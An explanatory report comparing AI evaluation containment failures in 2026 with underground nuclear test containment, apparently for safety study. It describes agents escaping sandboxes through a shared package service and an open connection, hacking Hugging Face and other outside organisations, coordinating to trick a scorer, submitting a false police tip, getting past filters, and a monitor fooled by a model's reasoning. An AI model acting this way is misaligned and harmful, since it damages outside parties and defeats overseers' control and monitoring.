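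The real agents had a further advantage, because they could combine partial results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined the board. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given an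 impossible task.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over 1,000 messages. One agent then began to coordinate the work of hundreds of others, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments.

These counts are approximate. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed, except where noted in the text. The researchers did not set out to check OpenAI's own report, so their work is better evidence for the number of agents than for OpenAI's account of the damage.

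According to that account, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code and some other private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also drafted a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never went into use.

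OpenAI thought the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for details of how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The attack also affected other organisations. The agents stored tools and stolen credentials in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI did not name. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used the application as a relay. Modal said its platform itself had not been compromised.

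Anthropic's and AISI's own systems stayed safe, but OpenAI's did not. On July 19, agents took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and moved from there into connected research systems. In a separate run the same day, another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package service. It used them to regain administrator control of the service, then took over a group of research servers. Its changes may have exposed part of OpenAI's research network to traffic from the internet. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

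The second of those runs shows another problem with sharing a service. A container and its contents are normally deleted when a test ends, but the package service kept what the agents had put there, so a later model could start where earlier ones had stopped without exchanging messages with them.

### The safeguards that testers had removed

Anthropic and OpenAI both later tried to find out whether the safeguards they had switched off for these tests would have made a difference.

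Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A separate system that checks each action of its coding agent would have blocked two of them. OpenAI found that a similar system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. It also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get, and in these preliminary experiments the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100.

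The companies ran these checks themselves, when they already knew what the models had done. Leaving the filters on would also have spoiled the measurement.

An instruction to stay within bounds, by contrast, needn't make the model any worse at attacking its assigned target, so a tester could keep it and lose little. But OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how much such an instruction would achieve on its own, because the surrounding software changed at the same time.

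### When a list of rules is the barrier

Anthropic disclosed another group of cases on October 9 in the report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In these cases, the models had access to real websites, and written rules were supposed to limit what they did there.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip for the police. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer. The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

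The model was instructed never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions did not forbid filling in a form. Whoever wrote them had evidently considered what could go wrong on an ordinary website, but not that a form might go to homicide detectives.

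In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Other models exploited software flaws on outside servers, or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that a model that couldn't complete its task found a way around a restriction instead of giving up.

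A longer list of rules might have prevented the false tip. It would have helped less with the government forms, because the model apparently went past an existing limit. A network filter that let the models read pages but not send anything would probably have stopped both, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks Anthropic wanted them to try.

The models in these cases were doing routine work rather than being tested for dangerous capabilities in the usual sense, and the harm was much smaller than in the hacking tests. The cases still matter for containment because a developer that reserved its strongest barriers for hacking tests would have missed them.

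### Other developers

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. With those cases, at least four developers and one government institute had suffered a containment failure by that autumn.

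On August 31, METR (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, said that an initial scan had produced no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first review missed an incident. AISI has also been searching its older tests, and had gone through about 40,000 transcripts when it published its report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

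The table sets out the failures at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI.

| Organisation | Intended barrier | Actual path | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking tests (January–July 2026) | A sandbox with no internet connection | A connection left open by mistake in a partner's environments | Break-ins at several outside organisations; data copied and records deleted at one; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
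| AISI, hacking test (July 2026) | Virtual machines around the institute's own systems; on the internet side, only the models' safety training | A connection that AISI had opened on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code; no real-world harm found |
| OpenAI, hacking tests (July 2026) | A separate container for each agent, with no direct internet connection | Flaws in a package service that all the sandboxes shared | Parts of Hugging Face compromised, along with some of OpenAI's own research systems |
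| Anthropic, other tests and internal use (reported October 2026) | Written rules about what models could do on real websites | Live internet access, with gaps in the rules and limits that models ignored | A false tip to the police, forms submitted on a government site and flaws exploited on outside servers |

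## Who noticed the releases, and what was stopped afterwards?

Nuclear testers planned every test as though it might leak, and had detectors, aircraft and emergency staff in place before they fired. AI testers in 2026 relied much more on the barrier. AISI noticed its agents' actions after three days, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face after nine days, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins. But noticing a release did not guarantee a good response. At Baneberry the cloud was clearly visible, and the government still wasn't ready to move people out of its path. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue.

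### Planning for a leak

By the 1980s, the Department of Energy, which ran the tests, monitored the test site, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitored the surrounding area. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agencies assumed before each test that an accident might happen, and went ahead only if they could still protect people afterwards.

Before a test, forecasters predicted where the fallout from a sudden venting would land. The EPA had marked out a "controllable" area, within about 125 miles of the control point, where it could send people indoors or evacuate them, give cattle stored feed and replace contaminated milk. The test had to wait if the predicted exposure was above 0.5 roentgens a year (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure) inside that area, or above 0.17 outside it. Testers also generally held off when the wind blew towards Las Vegas,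 or when fewer than three hours of daylight remained for tracking a cloud. Weather delayed about a third of all tests, in one case by 16 days.

The forecasters based their predictions on Pike, a small test that vented for 69 seconds in March 1964. Baneberry had released more radioactivity, but more slowly and with a larger share of gases that never settle, so Pike was the worse case for people downwind. A venting ten times as large as the model assumed would roughly double the distance that dangerous fallout travelled. The Office of Technology Assessment found this reassuring, though fallout that travelled twice as far could still reach another town.

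On the day of a test, nonessential staff left the area, usually everything north of the control point. A helicopter with a television camera circled over the device, while another helicopter and an aeroplane waited to follow any cloud. Nine radiation detectors stood around a typical drill hole, often with more inside the stemming. For one tunnel test in 1988, the crew installed 41 detectors. EPA staff waited at the ranches, mines and towns downwind.

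The EPA also watched for slower leaks. From 1981 it had a network of community monitoring stations, with 18 by the end of the decade. Local residents ran them, science teachers where possible. The stations posted their readings publicly and sent them to newspapers. The agency also tested milk from about 25 farms every month, because grazing cows concentrate fallout in their milk. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was "essentially no possibility" of a significant release going undetected.

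### What the public heard

The government detected leaks more reliably than it disclosed them. It announced a test in advance only if the explosion might noticeably shake Las Vegas. It announced any release that occurred during or just after a test, but it announced a later seep only if officials expected instruments outside the site to detect it. Many tests therefore remained secret, including some that had released radioactivity.

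EPA staff attended every explosion but not the drilling afterwards, and they depended on the Department of Energy to tell them about later releases. The department twice guessed wrongly that a release would not be detectable off the site. When a test called Riola leaked one evening in 1980, the EPA didn't hear about it for 12 and a half hours. In 1986, radioactivity from drilling after the Glencoe test also crossed the site boundary before the EPA knew. Both releases were very small, and the department's own instruments had tracked them well. The Office of Technology Assessment still thought secrecy about the tests was damaging public trust for little benefit, since it didn't hide them very well. It suggested announcing every test, or at least every one that released anything.

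### The aftermath of Baneberry

On the morning of the Baneberry test, about 900 people were in Area 12, which included a workers' camp three and a half miles northwest of the device. The forecast was for any radioactive cloud to drift south or east, so the test manager left the camp open. Instead, the wind carried the cloud over the camp. About 300 men were contaminated, according to the *Guide to the Baneberry Nuclear Test Trial Records* (UNLV Special Collections and Archives, 2022).

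Two of them were security guards, Harley Roberts and William Nunamaker. They stayed at their posts until the end of the day while others left, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Baneberry suit helped expose radiation dangers*. Both developed leukaemia and died in 1974, and their widows carried on a lawsuit against the government.

The judge, Roger Foley, issued his findings on negligence in 1984 and quoted them at length in *Roberts v. United States* (1989), an order of the federal district court in Nevada. He found the government negligent in what followed the test, but not in its choice of site, its weather forecast or its decision to leave the camp open. The Atomic Energy Commission's own manual required written emergency plans, but Area 12 had no evacuation plan and no procedure for accounting for people, checking them for radiation and promptly decontaminating them. Nobody had held drills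 or trained the guards who would have to carry out an evacuation.

Foley noted that the government "always assumed that each nuclear detonation would vent into the atmosphere". The test manager used that assumption to decide who was in danger, but nobody used it to prepare the people he judged safe.

Foley wrote that with proper training, nobody in Area 12 would have been exposed. That may be too confident, but there was some time to act. The lower winds were forecast at 5 to 10 knots, so a cloud would have taken roughly 20 to 35 minutes to travel three and a half miles.

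The widows had proved negligence, but they still lost because Foley found that the guards' radiation dose was too small to have caused their leukaemia. An appeals court refused a new trial in April 1996, after both women had died.

Monitors tracked Baneberry's radioactivity as far as the Canadian border, which raised doubts about whether the United States was complying with the 1963 treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission halted all testing while it reviewed its practices. The Office of Technology Assessment says the halt lasted seven months, but the Camphor test took place on June 29, 1971, so it can't have lasted much more than six. The review led to new procedures and the Containment Evaluation Panel, but Camphor still leaked.

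An earlier leak had ended tests meant to dig craters. In December 1968 one of these tests, Schooner, released radioactivity beyond the site, and officials never approved another.

### How long the AI testers took

The table shows the main dates in 2026.

| Tester | First attack or unsanctioned action outside the test | When the tester noticed | First public disclosure by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
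| OpenAI | July 9 (a Modal customer's application), July 11 (Hugging Face) | July 19 (alert), July 20 (link to Hugging Face) | July 21 |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | January | July and August | July 30 |

AISI reacted fastest. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity and found the malicious code it had submitted on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

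The detection was partly luck. The alert went off because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued longer. Someone on GitHub had also publicly challenged the code while the agent was still running.

Anthropic had no alert and searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. It says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It published the first three incidents a week after it started looking. Its later cases took longer to become public. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 became public 12 weeks later, on October 9.

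Hugging Face discovered its own break-in and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on July 20 and told the public a day later.

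OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the release if its agents had not also attacked OpenAI itself, although Hugging Face already had a good clue. In Nevada, the EPA's stations outside the test site provided a second check. In the AI incidents, companies and volunteers provided that check without knowing a test was under way.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack.

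- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board on the package service, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept connections. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **July 5:** After the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

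Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

On May 26, agents doing unrelated research had also used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. If it counts as the first outside action, the time until the July 19 alert increases to 54 days.

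The June 27 alert was the best chance to prevent the July attack. By the end of their investigation, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, which is close to how the attack began. But these findings did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who on July 5 and 6 still didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

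The decision to continue is easier to understand in a hacking test, where scanning and break-ins are part of the exercise. A sudden high radiation reading at the surface of a nuclear test is never part of the plan, so it is a clearer sign that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate knowing what to look for, and the June alert shows that a warning alone may not be enough. A new rule for severe alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

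### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert and blocked new ones by the next day. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. OpenAI decides case by case what may restart, and even lower-risk hacking tests didn't restart automatically.

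Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. By August 31 both had resumed. Anthropic required outside testers to:

- keep the sandbox offline by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
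- run a monitor that can end the exercise.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It promised real-time monitoring and said staff would have to justify internet access each time.

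After Baneberry, a single agency could halt all American nuclear testing, whereas in 2026 each AI organisation decided for itself what to pause and when to restart. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, and AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on July 25. A general halt on July 21 would have prevented those actions, even though AISI's barrier failed in a different way from OpenAI's.

A longer pause doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the cause. The Atomic Energy Commission resumed testing without a settled explanation of why Baneberry vented, but it had changed how experts reviewed every later test. OpenAI paused for two days in early July, which was long enough to close the routes it had found but not to discover that the agents could still communicate.

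### A dozen explosions and thousands of runs

In the 1980s the United States carried out a little over a dozen nuclear tests a year. AISI's comparison of two simulated networks alone took 122 runs, and Anthropic's first search covered 141,006. A developer can't hold a safety briefing for each run. Ten minutes on each of Anthropic's runs would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

Developers therefore need automatic monitors, but these produce false alarms. Anthropic's first search found six runs with attacks. A monitor that caught all six but also flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms, and only one alarm in 236 would be real. Staff could easily get used to dismissing alarms.

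A monitor would do better if it checked for events that should never happen, such as any internet traffic from a sandbox that is supposed to be offline. Such a check might have exposed Anthropic's open connection during the first run. It would not have helped AISI, which had allowed its agents to use the internet.

Nuclear testers also knew the exact moment of the explosion and could have everyone watching, whereas an AI run can last many hours and the agent can act at any point. Much of the Hugging Face attack took place over a weekend, and AISI's agents first went beyond their test on a Saturday. Neither organisation has blamed the delay on a lack of staff, but Nevada's daylight rule dealt with a similar risk by making sure people could follow any release.

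It would also be unfair to judge AI testers only against the Nevada testers of the 1980s, who had three decades of experience. Baneberry came 13 years after the first underground test, and the camp still had no evacuation plan. Anthropic had been running its hacking tests for less than a year and a half when it found the open connection.

The nuclear record of failures is also more complete than the AI one. Nevada's monitors would almost certainly have detected any large release, so the American list of large leaks is probably close to complete. An AI organisation that hasn't searched its old transcripts can't know how many attacks it has missed, and even a search can overlook one.

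## Which nuclear containment failures have a counterpart in AI testing?

At least six kinds of problem in nuclear testing resemble those in the AI incidents, but only two of the resemblances are more than superficial. In both, people had built the escape route themselves, either because the test needed it or by mistake.

The table grades each pairing. "Strong" means the same mechanism caused both failures and the same kind of repair would help. "Partial" means the mechanism is similar but the human mistake or the repair needed is different. "Weak" means the events look alike but have different causes.

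| Nuclear testing | AI testing | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gas escaped along pipes and cables | Agents escaped through a package service | Strong |
| The ground or tunnel was not as described | A sandbox had an internet connection nobody knew about | Strong |
| Misty Rain had no second vessel | Tests relied on a single barrier | Partial |
| Nobody expected a crater at Midas Myth | AISI did not revisit its decision on internet access | Partial |
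| Riola exploded too weakly | Agents got tasks they could not solve | Weak |
| Gas seeped out days or weeks later | Later runs found accounts and files from earlier ones | Weak |

### Openings that the test needs

Material often escapes most easily through the openings that a test needs. In Nevada, these were the openings for the cables and, in many tunnels, the pipe to the equipment. The Camphor test leaked through the pipe first and then around the cables. The figures in *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* imply that radioactive material escaped the first vessel in 11 of the 31 tunnel tests from 1970 to 1988. In one of the 11, Mission Ghost, it escaped through a hole that the crew had drilled after the explosion.

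OpenAI's research sandboxes had two openings of this kind, and agents got out through both. One was the package service, which agents found ways to make fetch from addresses they chose, a technique called server-side request forgery.

The other opening was WebCache, a service that fetched web pages for research projects. Agents used it in May to set up their relay on Hugging Face.

Some opening always remains in an AI test, as it did in the Nevada tests, although not every opening is needed. The engineers in Nevada had to let radiation reach their equipment, whereas the package service was arguably a convenience, and OpenAI has since removed it from that research environment. Anthropic now tells outside testers to allow only one connection by default, to the interface through which the sandbox exchanges text with the model, and to keep the keys for that interface outside the sandbox.

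The timing also differs. Doors could shut a tunnel's pipe within a second because the radiation had already passed, but an agent may need new software at any point in a run lasting many hours. The gas-blocked cable is therefore a better model than the pipe, because it carries a signal but no gas. An AI tester could similarly offer a fixed collection of packages on a machine with no internet connection. That machine would have to prevent agents from writing anything to it, because OpenAI's agents built their second message board with only the permissions needed to install a package.

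The lesson transfers strongly, because these differences affect how to seal an opening but not the need to find and seal every one. OpenAI's block on direct connections worked on July 9, but the agent went through the package service instead.

### A site that is not as described

The planners of Baneberry didn't know about the wet clay, and Anthropic and its partner Irregular didn't know that their sandbox was online. In both cases people missed warning signs, such as the drilling trouble at Baneberry.

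The signs in the AI case were much clearer. After the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, Anthropic (2026) showed separate copies of the model the result of each action, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. A person or program checking the results as they came in would probably have noticed the open connection early.

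The comparison with clay is unfair to the nuclear testers, though, because the clay was there naturally. People had built the sandbox, and they would have found the mistake if they had tried once to load a web page from inside it.

A finished tunnel is a better match for an AI test environment, because people built both, and crews checked the tunnel with low-pressure tracer gas before each test. They often ran a pressure test after the explosion to check that nothing could leak up through the chimney of broken rock.

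A gentle check like this finds an open path but may miss a weak barrier. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online on July 6, and later that day the service refused three requests for outside addresses. About 35 hours after those refusals, agents reached a public website, so the refusals were not proof of a good seal.

AI testers can do better than the Nevada crews here because they can test the barrier at full strength beforehand, which the crews could do only by setting off a nuclear explosion. Anthropic now requires such a test, in the form of a rehearsed escape. The rehearsal should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

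A few rehearsals can miss a rare escape. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping in each run, 100 rehearsals will show no escape about nine times in ten. A tester would need about 3,000 rehearsals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic advises partners to rehearse at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

Sandboxes also change more often than tunnels. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap in the sandbox, so a check from last month may no longer be valid. Anthropic wants a check before every evaluation.

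This pairing is strong too, as long as the comparison is with tunnels and not with clay.

### A barrier left out

The designers of Misty Rain thought the tunnels were big enough to do without the second containment vessel. Then the doors failed.

Like the designers of Misty Rain, AISI had a reason for leaving out the usual barrier. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but it deliberately left its hacking tests open to the internet.

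Anthropic's failure looks more like an oversight. It says it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security, moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. That effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic suggested that a test full of invented companies may seem low-risk because nothing in it is real.

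Misty Rain is rather weak evidence for extra barriers, since nothing escaped to the atmosphere by accident. Mighty Oak, a year later, is better evidence, because the third vessel held after the first two failed. The Office of Technology Assessment called redundancy in these tests "a requirement not an extravagance".

But an extra barrier helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the others. Anthropic checked whether one of its offline monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the attacks. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

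This was a common-mode failure, like the failure of Mighty Oak's doors. The false belief that the internet was simulated both weakened the model's restraint and misled the monitor. But hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. The monitor caught the attack by Anthropic's unreleased research model only because that model had noted the harm in its reasoning. Two monitors, one that saw the reasoning and one that didn't, would have caught both cases.

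I think this comparison only partly holds. AISI's decision resembles the one made for Misty Rain, and its promise to justify internet access each time is a suitable fix. Anthropic had a different problem, because it had to find the tests that its other precautions didn't cover.

### A hazard with no precedent

No tunnel test before Midas Myth had produced a crater, so nobody worked out the chance of one. A short clean record is poor evidence of safety. Even 20 tests without a crater would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 14% per test. The planners also hadn't used their records of craters above drill-hole tests.

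AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and its agents had never before aimed such deception at real people.

AISI also had related evidence, because Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level access to running programs to search for login credentials. Anthropic didn't draw the full conclusion from this evidence either. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

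A clean record is weaker evidence of safety in AI testing than in nuclear testing, because a new AI model may behave very differently from the last one, whereas one tunnel test was at least roughly like the next. In AISI's test, five of the seven models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. If AISI had tested only those five, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 7% of such runs would go wrong. But Mythos 5, one of the other two, went beyond the test in 21% of its runs.

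The two failures therefore needed different fixes, and the nuclear case is only a partial counterpart to the AI one. The planners of Midas Myth needed to use the evidence they already had. AISI had considered the risk, but it needed to reconsider its decision each time a more capable model arrived.

### A test that does not go as planned

The Riola test showed that containment can depend partly on the test working, because an explosion that weak may not form a good containment cage.

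An AI test can fail to work when nobody can solve the task as set. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. METR reports that the benchmark's creators think roughly 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that share applied to the tasks, at least 269 would be impossible to solve as intended, but only 198 remain unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models have sometimes received credit without using the intended flaw.

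METR convincingly explains how an impossible task leads to an escape. The agent can't succeed honestly, so it looks for a way to cheat the scorer. Because the task concerns a flaw in existing software, an obvious idea is to download another version or look for instructions online. That leads the agent to the package service, where it discovers the other agents.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Difficult tasks keep agents working longer, so the figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the task being impossible and how much from the extra time.

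Six of Anthropic's seven attacks also followed trouble with the assigned target. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. In the January run, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. The model detected this and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. During the run, it tried to end the task seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine.

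Mythos 5 was the exception. Following a clue inside the exercise, it chose to publish malicious software within about the first 70 of its nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic thinks publishing it on a simulated network may have been the intended solution. AISI also saw agents go beyond the test when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so an unsolvable task is not the only cause.

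Anthropic then built simulated tests to see how models behave when they can't succeed within the rules. In the hacking exercise, the model could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Claude model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Programming tasks: runs with an escape attempt |
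|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models differed greatly even though none had a permitted solution, so an unsolvable task doesn't determine what a model will do. Anthropic gave no results for a solvable version, so we can't tell from the table how much the missing solution contributed. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in the hacking exercise the models did serious harm only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

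In a third simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, none of these eight models attacked. But Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus in environments that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

Broken tasks may do harm well before a capability test by teaching models to cheat during training. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for broken tasks, opportunities to cheat and other faults.

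Despite this evidence, Riola is only weakly analogous to an unsolvable AI task. Riola's low yield weakened the barrier but also reduced the load on it. An unsolvable task leaves the sandbox as strong as before and gives the agent more reason to attack it. The remedies also differ, since Nevada's engineers needed plugs that would hold without a good stress cage, while AI testers need to check that their tasks can be solved.

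Riola still suggests that AI testers could usefully ask whether their containment would hold if the test itself failed. Anthropic and AISI both now want testers to confirm that each task has a solution. For the hardest hacking tasks, nobody may know whether a solution exists, so it is at least as important to give the model a way to stop and to check that this works.

### Releases that surface later

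Nevada's four late seeps, which reached the surface days or weeks after a test, were mostly small. The one from the Tierra test was the largest, and the other three released between 12 and 52 curies each.

AI agents leave behind accounts, passwords and files, and later agents at OpenAI and AISI found and used them. When Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, it also found users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other copies of the model had created.

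Starting on July 9, one of OpenAI's agents got the package service to store a doctored copy of some test software under the name of the genuine version. Any test that requested the genuine software, even much later, could have received the doctored copy and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

In both fields, a release can surface after the testers have moved on to something else, but the nuclear lesson transfers only weakly to AI. Seeping gas disperses and decays without making the next test more likely to leak, whereas a stolen key works until someone cancels it and makes the next escape easier. Nuclear testers could deal with a small seep by leaving their detectors in place. AI testers have to cancel keys and passwords and clean or rebuild shared services between runs.

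The 1973 Soviet test at Degelen Mountain is a closer nuclear match. Its gas came up above a tunnel that the testers had already used, so an earlier test may have left a path for the later one, as at OpenAI.

The American rule for spacing tunnel tests kept each new device out of rock damaged by the previous explosion. Two devices had to be separated by at least twice the sum of their cavity radii, plus 100 feet. For two 8-kiloton explosions, this comes to 540 feet. Each explosion permanently weakened the rock to a distance of only about 330 feet, so the second device would sit in sound rock. OpenAI did not fully separate its test runs. It gave each run a fresh container, but connected it to a package service that still held what earlier agents had left there.

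## Where does the comparison with nuclear testing break down?

Nuclear engineers had to contain hot gas, which cannot search for weak points in a barrier. AI testers may have to contain a system designed to solve problems, and escaping is sometimes the easiest solution. Adding more barriers therefore protects less in AI testing than the nuclear record suggests. AI tests are also far more numerous, nobody can set a firm upper limit on what a model can do, and stolen data doesn't decay as radioactive material does. But AI testers have some advantages, because they can stop a run halfway, rebuild the sandbox and replay the moment when things went wrong.

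### Gas weakens on its way out, but an agent can get stronger

Gas under pressure pushes on every opening at once and flows out through the one with the least resistance. It expands and cools as it flows, so in the standard Nevada tunnel the plugs of the outermost vessel could be half as strong as those of the vessel inside it.

An AI agent may be better equipped after it passes each barrier, because what it finds behind one can help it get through the next. After agents regained control of OpenAI's package service on July 19, they obtained access tokens for the services that store secret keys and manage permissions. According to OpenAI, the agents then used such credentials to change the network.

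Two barriers that fail independently when containing gas, or in ordinary breakdowns, can thus fail together when containing a model. Suppose a sandbox has a locked container and a network filter on a separate machine. If one crashes, the other keeps working. But if the same administrator's password controls both, an agent that finds it can open both. Years of accidental faults might never reveal this shared weakness.

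A model can also find ways out that an engineer would be unlikely to list. One of OpenAI's agents had a public screenshot service load a web page that collected data, then read the data from the screenshot.

An AI model can look for a way around a barrier, whereas gas from a nuclear test cannot search for another route when a sound plug stops it. Claude Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious software on PyPI, the Python package repository. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. The model took hundreds of actions to get past these obstacles, and even looked for cryptocurrency, before it found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

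The contrast is weaker for some of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models mostly used a connection that was already open, much as gas would. Models also differ in how persistently they try to get past a barrier. In a few experiments by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when a safety filter blocked an action, while Mythos 5 often tried a slight variation and ran into the filter again.

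### What a shared weakness does to three barriers

Suppose a sandbox has a container, a network filter and a monitor that can halt the run. Each fails 5% of the time when a model tries to get past it, and the model gets out only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Components can also fail together from a single cause, which is called a common-mode failure. Reliability engineers measure this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes that defeat the whole group at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability mathematics, puts the beta factor at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance.

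With a beta factor of 5%, a single cause defeats all three barriers in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, or 1 in 400. Separate failures of all three add about 0.0001, bringing the total to about 0.0026, or 1 in 380.

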